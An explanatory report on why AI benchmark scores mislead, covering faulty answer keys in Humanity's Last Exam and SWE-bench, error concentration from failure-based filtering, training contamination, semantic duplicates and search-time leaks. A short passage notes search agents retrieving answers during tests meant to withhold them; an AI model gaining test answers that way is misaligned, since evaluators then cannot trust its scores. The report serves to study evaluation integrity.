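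Tests that grade a program may reject working code because they check for details missing from the task description. Similarly, a grader that expects a fraction may reject a correct answer given as a decimal. Prompt formatting can also affect scores. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that formatting alone can shift accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. That is the extreme case, and the prompts Epoch AI compared on GPQA Diamond made little difference.

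Obstacles unrelated to the target capability are harder to identify, because the same obstacle can be a fault in one test and part of what another is meant to measure. Terminal-Bench is a benchmark of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands to a computer. In *What Makes a Good Terminal Bench Task*, Bercovich wants the difficulty to come from the problem itself, not from a fussy output format, a needlessly awkward environment or assumptions that only the author knows. METR, by contrast, welcomes messy data and a faulty Python installation as part of ordinary work. Both can be right, because an engineer's job includes repairing a broken installation, but a test of whether a model can design an algorithm should not depend on such repairs.

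One way to recognise all these faults is to imagine an expert who has the target capability and is given only the model's input. If the expert could do everything the item requires and still be marked wrong, the item is faulty.

### Why filtering by failure collects errors

Builders of hard benchmarks often test draft questions on current models and keep only those that the models fail. This removes easy questions, but it also removes a much larger share of sound questions than of faulty ones.

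Suppose contributors write 1,000 draft questions, and 50 of them (5%) have wrong answer keys. The models solve 80% of the 950 sound drafts, and filtering those out leaves 190. All 50 drafts with wrong keys stay in, because a model that gives the right answer is marked wrong. The benchmark then has 240 questions, of which 50 (about 21%) are faulty, so the filter has made the error rate about four times as high.

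If e is the share of faulty drafts and s the share of sound drafts that the models solve, the faulty share after filtering is

e/(e + (1 − e)(1 − s))

| Sound drafts that models solve | Faulty share after filtering, from 5% faulty drafts |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5% |
| 50% | 10% |
| 80% | 21% |
| 90% | 34% |
| 95% | 51% |

So as models improve, a team that filters its questions with stronger models ends up with a larger share of faulty ones, even if it writes them as carefully as its predecessors did. Reviewers can reverse this only if they are very good at finding faults. To bring the share from 21% back down to 5%, they would have to catch 40 of the 50 faulty questions without throwing out any sound ones.

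The calculation assumes that no model gives the same wrong answer as the key. If the author's mistake is common, some model will probably make it too, and the question will drop out. An ambiguous question stays in only if the models read it differently from its author. If half the faulty drafts dropped out for these reasons, the faulty share would be 12%, still more than twice the original rate.

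An unfiltered benchmark runs into the same problem once models are good enough, as Wei found with Natural Questions. If 5% of the answers in the key are wrong, a model that solves 99% of the sound questions will be marked wrong on about 60 questions per thousand, and 50 of those will be errors in the key.

### Humanity's Last Exam

The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and the data company Scale AI built Humanity's Last Exam with nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) describes the exam, which has 2,500 public questions, 41% of them in mathematics, and a private set. About a quarter are multiple choice, and the rest require a short exact answer. Contributors competed for $500,000 in prizes, and anyone with an accepted question could become a co-author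 of the paper.

The organisers first tested each question on several leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and o1. A question with an exact answer passed only if every model got it wrong, but a multiple-choice question could still pass if one model got it right, since that model might have guessed. The organisers logged over 70,000 attempts, of which about 13,000 passed. If just 3% of the attempts had wrong answer keys, and the models never matched those wrong answers, those attempts would have made up 16% of the questions that passed.

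Reviewers with graduate degrees then helped contributors improve their questions, and a second round of review cut some 6,000 candidates to the final set. The organisers asked reviewers mainly to check that questions followed the guidelines, and did not expect them to verify each solution in full. The review was therefore a weak check for wrong answer keys, which the filter had made more common among the remaining questions.

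Early scores were very low, at 2.7% for GPT-4o and 8.0% for o1. This is partly because the organisers had used both models to filter the questions. The models still scored above zero because their answers are partly random. A model that solves a question half the time has an even chance of failing it in a single check and may well solve it later. The organisers warn against reading small changes near zero as progress.

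#### The audits and the reply

After the release, the organisers paid for reports of errors. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Text Only)* records that by April 2025 they had removed the correctly reported errors. They also checked the questions that a model could solve only with a search tool, and removed those whose answers were easy to find online. They replaced some of the removed questions with others from a reserve pool. The exam shrank from the 2,700 questions described in Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Preview)* to 2,500, and scores hardly changed.

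Later that year, the research organisation FutureHouse checked the biology and chemistry questions against published literature, using human reviewers and AI. It concluded that about 29% of the answers were wrong or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong or misleading*. FutureHouse also released a smaller set of questions that passed its checks.

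The organisers replied with their own audits. They had recruited students from leading American universities to fully solve 200 questions, used the results to remove or revise similar questions, and then repeated the audit on 200 others. They estimated that experts disagreed with the answer key on 15.4% of the final questions. If that figure rests on the second sample alone, chance could move it by about 5 points either way. For a subset in biology, chemistry and health, they found 18% disagreement, which rose to 25% when they counted a question as disputed if even one expert dissented. Much of the gap between their figure and FutureHouse's may therefore come from how each counted disputed questions.

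The organisers have a good argument for using several reviewers, since in some cases one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper that settled a question and the others had missed it. They also argue that a literature search cannot confirm some answers because they come from the authors' own experiments. Such answers may well be right, but this defence is weaker because the organisers also promise answers that are easy to verify, and outsiders cannot check an unpublished experiment.

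The problem is similar in physics. Yeadon and colleagues needed reliable questions for a study of whether models can spot errors in each other's reasoning. They reviewed 99 questions closely and found 16 with incorrect or physically impossible reference answers, which they reported to the organisers. They had picked questions with exact answers that required several steps of reasoning, so the 16% may not hold for the physics questions as a whole. They kept 79 questions, 14 of them with corrected reference answers, and three leading models answered 65% correctly. If the models did as well on those 14 as on the others, the original reference answers would have lowered their score by 11 or 12 points.

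#### What changed when the keys did

Zhai and colleagues at Alibaba reviewed all 2,500 questions. Outside experts judged each one, several models attempted it eight times, and internal reviewers made the decision. They passed 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. The 27% that passed unchanged understates how much of the exam was sound, because many of the revisions changed only the explanation accompanying an answer, which doesn't affect scores, and "uncertain" often meant that the reviewers could not settle the matter. They usually marked doubtful questions in engineering and the humanities as uncertain, whereas in mathematics and biology they more often found a definite error in the answer key.

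The test results give a better idea of how many faults affected scores. On the questions without images, Gemini 3 Pro's score rose from 40% to 48% after the revision, and GPT-5.2's from 33% to 43%. On only the questions whose wording or answer changed, the gains were 30 and 38 points respectively. Dividing the overall gain by the gain on the changed questions gives the share of questions that changed, which is about 26% for both models.

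All seven models in the results scored higher on the repaired questions than on the exam as a whole. Grok 4.1, for example, got 43% of the repaired questions right and 29% overall. One possible explanation is that many of these questions had passed the filter because they were faulty, not because they were hard. Another is that Zhai and colleagues used models' answers to help repair the keys, which may have moved some keys towards the answers models tend to give, even though experts had the final say.

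The revision broke one tie but otherwise left the order of the seven models unchanged. The faulty exam was therefore nearly as good for ranking them, but its scores considerably understated how much expert-level science they could do.

Wrong answer keys also distorted the exam's measurement of overconfidence. The exam asks models to state how confident they are, and the organisers took the many confident wrong answers as evidence that models fail to recognise the limits of their knowledge. GPT-5.2's calibration error, which measures the mismatch between stated confidence and accuracy, fell from 63 to 28 on the questions that Zhai and colleagues changed, but only from 45 to 36 over the whole exam. Most of the overconfidence was therefore real, but some of it came from correct answers that had been marked wrong.

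By August 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam*, a results page from an independent testing company, listed Claude Fable 5 first with 55.5% and Claude Opus 5 second with 54.9%. If 15% of the answers in the exam's key are wrong, a score of 55% could mean that a model solves about two-thirds of the sound questions. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists the original exam as a legacy test and uses a version called HLE-Diamond in its main index. The exam's organisers have announced HLE-Rolling, an edition they will keep correcting and extending, so that researchers can switch to it when errors in the original stop scores from rising.

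### SWE-bench Verified

The tests used to grade programming tasks can be wrong, just as answer keys can. The tasks in SWE-bench come from 12 public Python projects, where someone reported a problem and a programmer later fixed it. The model receives the report and the code as it was before the fix. It passes if its own fix satisfies tests that it never sees. Some tests check that the problem is fixed, and others check that the rest of the code still works.

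OpenAI knew that many of the original SWE-bench tasks were unfair. In 2024 it had experienced engineers review 1,699 of them, with three reviewing each task, and published the 500 that passed as SWE-bench Verified. In the six months to early 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tasks.

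The audit covered 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every problem they raised. The reviewers found serious flaws in 82 tasks (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests were too narrow and accepted only one way of writing the solution. In 26, the tests were too wide and checked for things that were not in the task description. The other 7 had assorted faults.

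One narrow test belonged to a task about a tool that draws diagrams of programs. The task was to make the diagrams show what type of data each variable holds. The original programmer wrote a new function called `get_annotation` for this, and the tests load that function by name, so a model that solves the problem perfectly but calls its function something else fails with an error before the tests begin. A wide test came from a fix for three separate reports about one mathematical function. The task description contained only the last report, and models often fixed the problem it described but failed the tests for the other two.

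The 59.4% figure applies only to tasks that a strong model often failed. If the other 362 tasks in SWE-bench Verified were all sound, 16% of the benchmark's tasks would be flawed. Even so, at least 82 flawed tasks got past three reviewers each in 2024.

OpenAI also found signs that models had seen the tasks in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One of them depended on a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not clearly ask for, but the model's reasoning included the detail that this parameter had appeared around version 4.1 of the software. OpenAI also used another model to probe GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks. Each of the three reproduced the original fix or exact wording from the description for at least some tasks.

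Overly narrow tests and memorisation make each other worse. If a test accepts only a function with one particular name, a model that remembers the original code can pass where a better programmer would fail. Near the top of the scale, a higher score may then reflect more exposure to the answers rather than more skill.

OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a set of longer tasks from public and private projects. Its probes had found fewer and milder signs that models had been exposed to the SWE-bench Pro tasks. OpenAI later audited that benchmark too, and *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation.

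The best pass rate on those tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model with that score must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, so some broken tasks can still be passed. Some of the tests in SWE-bench Pro were so lenient that they accepted incomplete work. Lenient tests make a benchmark look easier than it is, and a review that starts from models' failures will tend to miss them.

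### Repairs and what they cost

The most direct way to check an answer key is to have experts solve the questions again, but few people can solve very hard questions, and each question may take them hours. The organisers of Humanity's Last Exam did this for 400 questions. Repairing a question takes even more work. Zhai and colleagues had two teams independently propose corrections and a third group choose between them, but more than a quarter of the exam remained unresolved.

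Starting with the items that strong models fail saves work, since faults collect there. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified took at least 828 individual reviews, compared with about 5,100 for the original selection in 2024. Models' stated confidence can narrow the search further. A confident answer that disagrees with the key is a reason to check the key. Low confidence can point to a fault in the question, since the models tested by Zhai and colleagues became 2 to 11 points more confident after the researchers repaired faulty wording. Neither sign proves a fault, because several models can share a mistake, so an expert still has to decide.

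Models can also do some of the reviewing. For SWE-bench Pro, an automatic filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents then inspected the code and ran the tests, and a researcher made the final judgement that 200 of the tasks were broken. Separately, five engineers reviewed each of the 286 tasks and found 249 broken. The agents were worst at spotting tests that were too lenient, which the engineers named as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents in 4.1%.

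An audit limited to failures can't be used to estimate how many faults lie elsewhere. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026) describes a broader audit of a test in which models translate questions into database queries. Experts checked the reference queries that serve as the answer key. They reviewed all 73 suspect queries, 40 drawn at random from cases where the grader had rejected answers but nothing pointed to the key, and another 40 from cases where it had never rejected an answer. The experts did not know which group a query came from, and they had to run each query instead of just reading it. The last two groups added 80 reviews, but they provide an estimate of the error rate among items that looked fine.

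For program tests, Bercovich recommends checking the outcome rather than the method. The tests should accept any correct solution, avoid inspecting the source code, and leave no way to pass without doing the work. He advises task writers to carry out the task themselves and then read the records of failed runs to see whether the agent failed because the task was difficult or because the instructions were unclear. Such tests are hard to extract from existing projects, because programmers write tests to confirm the particular change they have just made. OpenAI now favours tasks that experienced developers write specifically for evaluation. In GDPval, its benchmark of professional work, experts write the tasks privately and trained reviewers grade the results as a whole. This avoids brittle tests, but OpenAI has to pay people to grade the results as well as write the tasks.

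## How does memorisation raise a score?

Leaked answers raise a model's score above what the model can do. Answers can reach a model even if nobody published the test. Angulo and colleagues distinguish five routes by what the information is about and whether it reaches the model in training or during the test.

### Five routes to an answer

In the most familiar case, the test items get into the training data, as the HumanEval problems did for ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base. Hidden grading rules can leak too. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* describes a task that asks for a four-part harmony in the style of a Bach chorale. When the researchers asked Kimi K3.1 Pro, a recent Chinese model, to list its instructions, it gave the four vocal ranges that the hidden tests check, although the task description mentions none of them. The model could have learned those ranges from a music textbook, but it stated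 apparent hidden rules while solving 9 of 63 tasks, and its predecessor did so in only 1.

A model may also have read the document that a test question is based on. Suppose doctors write a private test in clinical genetics from published case reports. The model has never seen the questions, but it has read the reports and can name the gene because it remembers the case. Keeping the questions private doesn't prevent this, because the reports were already public.

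Training data can also include later events that reveal an answer. A question might present the evidence available in 2020 and ask which gene will turn out to cause a disease. If researchers have since found the gene, and the training data include their discovery, the model can recall the answer instead of predicting it, even if the question is new and unpublished.

Even when nothing about a test item has leaked, a model can answer it by following a template if the training data contain enough items with the same pattern. Angulo and colleagues point to models that do well on new word problems but fail when someone changes the names or numbers. Developers can deliberately create such training data by generating items that resemble a benchmark's, which *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* calls benchmaxxing. Keeping a test private does not prevent this if its items follow a familiar pattern.

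In the remaining route, a model with tools comes across the answers during the test. Agents have done this in tests that were meant to withhold the answers. Whether it happens depends on what the model can reach in a particular run, so benchmark builders cannot rule it out in advance. Angulo and colleagues want testers to disclose it with each score.

Keeping a test private prevents only leaks of the items themselves, including reworded or translated copies, and that protection ends if the test becomes public.

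### A formula for inflation

How much a leak adds to a score depends on how many items leaked and on how the model would have done without them. A simple model of this is

score = p + c · r · (1 − p)

Here p is the model's true accuracy, c is the share of items that leaked, and r is the chance that the model correctly answers a leaked item it would otherwise fail. Suppose a test has 100 items, with p = 0.6, c = 0.3 and r = 0.5. Without leaks, the model would solve 60 items and fail 40. Of those 40, 12 have leaked, and the model answers 6 of the 12 correctly because of the leak, so it scores 66%.

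A leak adds nothing on items that the model would have solved anyway, so the same leak raises a stronger model's score by less. With p = 0.9, it adds 1.5 points. A true gap of 30 points between the two models would appear as 25.5 points.

As with ERNIE's score on HumanEval, knowing which items leaked gives only a range for the true accuracy. If the score is 66% and 30% of the items leaked, the range is from 51%, if the leak let the model answer every leaked item it would otherwise have failed, to 66%, if it helped with none of them. We need an estimate of r to narrow the range.

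The formula assumes that the leaked items are as hard as the others and that a leak never turns a right answer into a wrong one. It also assumes that a leak affects only the items that leaked, which is not always true.

### Copies, model size and forgetting

Researchers measure r by deliberately leaking test questions into the training data. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (*How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, 2024) trained models on web text mixed with questions from seven benchmarks. They repeated some questions 4 times and others up to 144 times, and kept another 10,000 out of the training text. The table gives values of r calculated from their results. Each value is the gain on leaked questions divided by the share of questions the model got wrong without a leak. Model size is the number of parameters, which are the values that training adjusts.

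| Model size | Accuracy without a leak | r with 4 copies | r with 12 copies | r with 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42% | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.94 |
| 350 million | 45% | 0.20 | 0.46 | 0.92 |
| 774 million | 49% | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| 1.6 billion | 52% | 0.32 | 0.63 | 0.90 |

With four leaked copies of each test item, the smallest model correctly answered a tenth of the items it would otherwise have failed, and the largest answered about a third. With 144 copies, models of every size correctly answered nearly all the items they would otherwise have failed.

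These models were trained on about 20 tokens (words or fragments of words) per parameter, a standard ratio for using computing power efficiently. Most recent models are trained on far more, which weakens the effect of a leak. When the smallest model was trained on twice the standard amount, 12 copies of each leaked question gave it an 18-point advantage on those questions. At 15 times the standard amount, Bordt and colleagues could no longer detect an advantage.

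This happens because models forget. In another run, they inserted the questions only during an early stretch of training and then continued with clean text. After further training on five times the standard amount of text, even the effect of 144 copies had disappeared. They also inserted benchmark questions four times into the training data of OLMo-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, which raised its accuracy by an average of 17 points. Training for another 13% of the remaining schedule removed 87% of that gain, leaving about 2 points.

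Forgetting is not always complete. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) used the same questions and found that 144 copies still had a statistically significant effect after a similar amount of further training. The smallest number of copies also had a significant effect, but the numbers in between did not, probably because the groups of questions differed in difficulty.

*Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) tested larger models, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. The researchers inserted passages, biographies and test items up to 256 times into training texts of 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. Models trained on the larger text memorised less from the same number of copies, and models could forget material from early in training if it did not appear again. The number of copies therefore matters relative to the amount of other training text.

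Leaks inflate scores for longer when they are spread across training than when they are concentrated at one point. In *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025) added translation tests to the training data of models of the same two sizes. They scored the results with BLEU, a 0-to-100 measure of how closely a translation matches a reference. A concentrated leak raised scores sharply before the effect faded, while a leak spread through training left the largest inflation at the end. Accidental leaks are probably more like the spread-out kind, because the same text appears on many web pages and developers shuffle their data.

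Leaking both the original text and its translation inflated scores by up to 9 BLEU points in the smaller model and 30 in the larger. Training on test items can also improve translation in general, so Kocyigit and colleagues tested the models on the following year's test, which had not leaked. The gains there were up to 26 points smaller, so most of the largest improvements were inflation. For three languages that were otherwise missing from the training data, even 100 copies made almost no difference, apparently because a model needs some knowledge of a language before a leaked translation can raise its score.

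Bordt's experiments used multiple-choice questions with short answers. A model that has to write out a long solution needs many more copies of the test in its training text before its score rises much. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, trained small models on text containing up to 3,162 copies of the test problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. With up to about 10 copies, the models scored hardly better than with none, but at around 100 copies their scores jumped to near the maximum.

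A model can answer a multiple-choice question if it makes the right option slightly more probable than the others, but to recite a solution it has to continue correctly at every token. If it does so 99% of the time at each step, it completes a 20-token answer 82% of the time and a 400-token answer only 2% of the time. This also explains why choosing words more randomly hurt the heavily contaminated models most. With 1,000 copies of the test data in the training set, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 cut the score by a factor of about 40. The gains came entirely from recitation, since they vanished when Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the problems or changed the numbers.

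When benchmark questions leak into training at a late stage, later training has little chance to weaken their effect. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports an experiment in fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. A model with 7 billion parameters averaged 42.5% on six benchmarks after fine-tuning on 15,000 clean examples. Replacing a third of those examples with three copies of all six benchmarks raised the average to 53.3%. Fine-tuning on 1.2 million clean examples gave a higher average, 61.2%, although the contaminated model scored higher on two of the six benchmarks.

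Accidental leaks have had mixed effects. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) checked six multiple-choice benchmarks and found between 1% and 47% of each one's items in public web data. Models generally did better on the exposed items of ARC and HellaSwag, but hardly any better on those of MMLU. *What Improves During Pretraining?* (2026) detected no rise in a 4-billion-parameter model's grasp of the right answers after any benchmark's release. The overlaps it found between benchmarks and training text came mostly from source pages such as WikiHow, not from answer keys, but it searched only a sample of the training text.

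These results suggest that a few copies early in a long training run add little to a score, but many copies, or a few near the end, can add a lot.

### LeakScale

In most benchmarks, a model could have worked out some of the leaked answers itself. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) removes that possibility. Each of its 2,048 tasks is a database query or a small Python program with one value missing. The model sees four candidate values and a key, but only a private register links the key to the right value. A model that has not seen the leaked answers can therefore only guess, and scores about 25%.

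Singh split the tasks into two halves and trained two versions of each model, giving each version the answers to a different half. Every task was therefore leaked for one version and clean for the other, so higher scores on leaked tasks can't be explained by those tasks being easier or by the effect of extra training alone.

The leak raised the accuracy of Mistral 7B by 3.2 points on database queries and 7.2 on Python. For the larger Gemma 4 31B, the gains were 10.7 and 4.3 points. These gains correspond to values of r between 0.04 and 0.14, which are low given that each version was trained on every leaked answer 64 times.

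The gains remained when Singh reworded the tasks (3.2 to 10.3 points) or renamed the database tables and data fields (2.8 to 5.6 points). But Schaeffer's models lost all of their gains when the wording changed. They had memorised long solutions word for word, whereas LeakScale leaks a single fact that is equally useful in any wording. Rewording a test is therefore a poor defence if a short answer has leaked.

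LeakScale shows that a leak can raise a score, but not how much accidental leaks add to published scores. Singh added the answers late in training and trained only one version for each half. The temperature and the strength of the added training also differed between the four combinations of model and language, so the gains do not show whether larger models are more susceptible.

### Answers found by searching

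Search-time contamination occurs when a model with web access retrieves a test question together with its answer. Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Time Data Contamination*, found that three search agents did this for about 3% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam. When the researchers blocked the website that held the copies, accuracy on the affected questions fell by about 15%. This amounts to at most half a point on the whole exam, which would matter only between models that are nearly tied. The full effect could be larger, because other websites may also have held answers.

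Wang, Zhang and colleagues studied six medical benchmarks in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026). The questions in these benchmarks circulate widely on sites for exam candidates. On MedMCQA, which is drawn from Indian entrance exams, their main agent came across the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions while searching. Finding an answer usually led to a correct response, but finding only the question or the benchmark's name did not reliably help.

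One estimate is that finding answers online raised a search agent's score by up to 4%, based on 149 biology and chemistry questions in Humanity's Last Exam. This matches the difference between the agent's overall score, 24.8%, and its score of 20.8% on questions where no suspicious web address appeared in the search results. But the questions without such addresses may have been harder. The agent found an explicit answer to only 3 of the 149 questions, so these answers can't have added more than 2 points.

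Even frequent exposure may hardly change a score. Gemini Deep Research, Google's research agent, visited pages containing both question and answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, a test based on the American medical licensing exam. It scored 99% with search and 97% without. By the formula, with c = 0.6 and p = 0.97, the leak could have added at most 1.8 points. The score is still poor evidence that the agent can research an unfamiliar case, because for most of the questions it had opened a page that contained the answer.

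### Do leaks change the ranking?

Xiao and Cheng (2026) tested whether leaks had favoured some models over others. In *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, they ranked 47 public models on the original items of four benchmarks and again on paraphrases of those items. The two rankings were almost identical, and no model moved by more than three places. When they added models that other researchers had deliberately trained on the test items, one fell 17 places on the paraphrased GSM8K. All 47 public models come from older families such as Llama 3 and Qwen1.5, so their stable rankings do not rule out cases like ERNIE's fall from first place to last.

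On average, the models trained on test items gained 18.7 points more on the original wording than on the paraphrases, after a correction for difficulty. Two models trained only on the official practice questions showed no such advantage. However, this comparison detects only gains that depend on the wording. It does not detect a gain that is equal on the originals and the paraphrases, even if that gain does not extend beyond the benchmark.

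### Semantic duplicates and shallow generalisation

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, looked for gains of that kind. A semantic duplicate is a training example that is worded differently from a test item but teaches a model all it needs to solve that item. For instance, one task in MBPP, a benchmark of short Python problems, is to write a function that flattens a nested list into a single list. The training data of the open model Olmo 3 contain a function that does this by a different method. The two programs share little text, but a model that has learned the one in the training data can solve the MBPP task.

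#### The search

Spiesberger and colleagues searched all the data from Olmo 3's later training stages and a 1% sample of the much larger data from the first stage. They used a program that turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar content get similar lists. For each benchmark item, they took candidates from the closest 0.1% of matches, and a language model judged whether these were duplicates. A stronger model then rechecked the pairs the first model had flagged.

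They found at least one semantic duplicate for every problem in MBPP and for 76% of those in CodeForces, a set of competitive programming problems. They found none for MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories such as murder mysteries. For ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, they found exact copies of about half the test items. The Olmo team has since fixed this error.

They consider their counts lower bounds, because the judge missed some duplicates and they searched only part of the data. But false alarms raise the counts. With 100 candidates per problem, a judge that wrongly flagged 1% of non-duplicates would find at least one false duplicate for 63% of problems. In a check against human labels, the first judge wrongly flagged up to 5.5%. The recheck will have removed some of these errors, but the figure for CodeForces remains uncertain. The finding for MBPP is more reliable, since 40% of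 the sampled matches were duplicates, far more than such errors could produce.

The usual filters caught few of these pairs. Developers typically remove training examples that share a long string of characters or words with a test item. The most effective method, which looks for shared strings of 50 characters, removed 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.3% of the MBPP duplicates. All the methods together removed 10.9% and 0.6%. These figures may make the filters look somewhat worse than they are, because the Olmo team had already filtered its data and may have removed the easiest cases.

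#### Training on half a benchmark

To test how duplicates affect scores, Spiesberger and colleagues split each of three benchmarks in half. They fine-tuned Olmo 3 on exact or semantic duplicates of one half, along with worked solutions written by Claude Opus 4.5. They then tested it on the original items from both halves. Each benchmark had a related one as a control: TrueDetective for MuSR, ARC-Challenge for ZebraLogic and HumanEval for MBPP.

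| Training data | Benchmark before | Seen half after | Unseen half after | Control before | Control after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, exact copies | 66.0% | 87.9% | 87.3% | 28.3% | 27.7% |
| MuSR, regenerated stories | 66.0% | 85.8% | 86.2% | 28.3% | 29.3% |
| ZebraLogic, exact copies | 36.9% | 48.4% | 43.4% | 50.1% | 49.5% |
| ZebraLogic, paraphrases | 36.9% | 39.2% | 36.2% | 50.1% | 49.3% |
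| MBPP, exact copies | 46.4% | 63.0% | 48.8% | 55.3% | 49.2% |
| MBPP, semantic duplicates | 46.4% | 55.1% | 53.6% | 55.3% | 67.0% |

On MuSR, the model gained about 20 points on both the half of the items it had seen and the half it hadn't, so it can't merely have memorised the seen items. Fine-tuning on the closest matches that were not duplicates left the score between 65% and 69%, so similar text wasn't enough to produce the gain either. Spiesberger and colleagues use "shallow generalisation" for a gain that extends to unseen items of the same benchmark but not to related benchmarks.

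In the formula, shallow generalisation raises p on this benchmark, but the ability the benchmark is meant to measure may not have changed. Removing the leaked items from the test would not bring the score back down, because the model also does better on the remaining items.

The evidence that the gain was shallow is weaker than the evidence that scores rose. As Spiesberger and colleagues admit, Olmo 3 scored 28% on TrueDetective, where guessing gives about 24%. A model that can hardly do a test might become a better reasoner without scoring higher on it. Their control for the logic puzzles is a set of science questions, which are hardly related. Part of the gain on MuSR may also come from imitating a stronger model's way of solving mysteries, since solutions by a better teacher raised scores further.

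The other two benchmarks do not show the same pattern. Training on paraphrased logic puzzles barely raised the score, and training on puzzles altered in three ways at once lowered it to 28%. Many of the "unseen" puzzles had been in Olmo 3's earlier training data. On MBPP, training on semantic duplicates raised the control score by 12 points, more than it raised the score on either half of MBPP, which suggests the model got better at writing short programs in general.

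#### A realistic dose

Fine-tuning on only duplicates exaggerates what happens in practice, so Spiesberger and colleagues also tested a lower proportion of duplicates. From the MBPP search, they estimated that about 4 in every 10,000 training examples are semantic duplicates of any given item. They fine-tuned three models on 10,000 examples that included four duplicates of each of 125 MuSR items, and compared them with models fine-tuned on only clean examples.

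After ten passes through the data, the contaminated models scored higher than the clean versions on unseen items, by 11.4 points for Olmo 3, 9.9 for Qwen3 and 11.4 for Qwen3.5. The Olmo 3 result is the least convincing, because the two versions were level halfway through and more than half of the final gap came from the clean version getting worse.

This amount of duplication is realistic for MBPP, whose short everyday programming problems have many natural duplicates, but the search found none for MuSR. Because the experiment duplicated 125 items at once, MuSR problems made up 5% of the training examples. The result therefore shows what would happen if story puzzles were as common in training data as basic Python exercises. It doesn't establish that published MuSR scores are 10 points too high.

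Training on leaked items does not always help a model with unseen ones. *Hubble* inserted test items into the first stage of training, which mostly left accuracy on other items unchanged. Those items were scattered among billions of tokens of other text, whereas Spiesberger's models were trained on test items with worked solutions in a short final stage. Shallow generalisation may depend on that kind of concentrated training.

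### Is training on common tasks legitimate?

Spiesberger and colleagues raise a fundamental objection to their own work. If developers can train models on every common task, they may not need models that can handle unfamiliar problems. For example, programmers often flatten nested lists, so a published function that does this is ordinary code, not a leaked test answer. Removing all such examples from the training data would reduce contamination of the test but make the model worse at programming.

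They accept the point but say developers should then state openly that training and test data are not separate. They add that even very wide coverage of known tasks may not amount to an ability to handle new ones.

The objection holds when the claim is about the tasks the model has practised. If a company wants a model to write routine Python functions, a high score on MBPP is good evidence whether or not the model has practised such functions, as long as it hasn't memorised the test items. The objection doesn't hold when people use the score to measure general reasoning, or to compare two models when only one has practised that type of problem.

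A benchmark's score also depends on its mix of tasks, which may not match the work. Suppose a model solves 90% of problems of the types it practised in training and 50% of others. If 80% of a benchmark's problems are of practised types, the model scores 82%. In a job where only 40% are, it would succeed 66% of the time. The benchmark would overstate the model's usefulness by 16 points, even though no item had leaked and all the training was legitimate. Such a gap is likely when the test items are more common tasks than those in the work, and in CodeForces the easier problems did more often have duplicates in the training data.

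## How can memorisation be detected?

A developer can search its own training data for test items. Outsiders seldom have those data, so they have to infer from a model's behaviour whether it was trained on a test. With some models they can see the probability the model assigns to each word, but with most commercial ones they see only the text of the answers.

### Searching the training data

The usual search for test items in training text cuts each item into overlapping runs of, say, eight words and counts how many occur in that text. An invented example is "A baker fills 4 trays with 12 rolls each and sells half of them. How many rolls are left?" Its 19 words make 12 runs, and a web page with an exact copy of the item contains all 12. If "trays" is changed to "pans" and "sells" to "donates", only one run still matches, although the problem and its answer are the same.

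Checking for text overlap finds copies but misses rewordings, which is why the standard filters removed so few of the semantic duplicates in Olmo 3's training data. It also gives false alarms when a test item quotes something widely available online, such as a famous speech, because the matching pages contain the speech but not the question. Spiesberger and colleagues found those duplicates with embedding search, which compares texts by content. This method finds both copies and rewordings, but it also returns many harmless texts on the same subject.

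When the training data are secret, researchers can search the web for the test questions instead. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, looked up 513 questions from MMLU, nine from each of the multiple-choice test's 57 academic and professional subjects. They flagged a question if more than 30% of its eight-word sequences appeared in the top search results and the correct answer appeared there too. They flagged 13.8% of the questions. Philosophy had the highest rate, 66.7%, but that was only six of nine questions. Such a search shows what a developer could have collected, which may differ from what went into the training data.

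### Is the text too probable?

A language model gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. Membership inference uses these probabilities to judge whether a text was in the training data. The simplest statistic is the average log-probability of the tokens, which tends to be higher for training text. But plain or repetitive text is also easy to predict, so it causes false alarms.

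Two common refinements try to correct for this. Min-K% averages only the least probable tokens, because unseen text usually contains a few surprising words and memorised text contains fewer. The zlib ratio adjusts for how much an ordinary compression program can shrink the text, so that text doesn't look memorised merely because it is repetitive.

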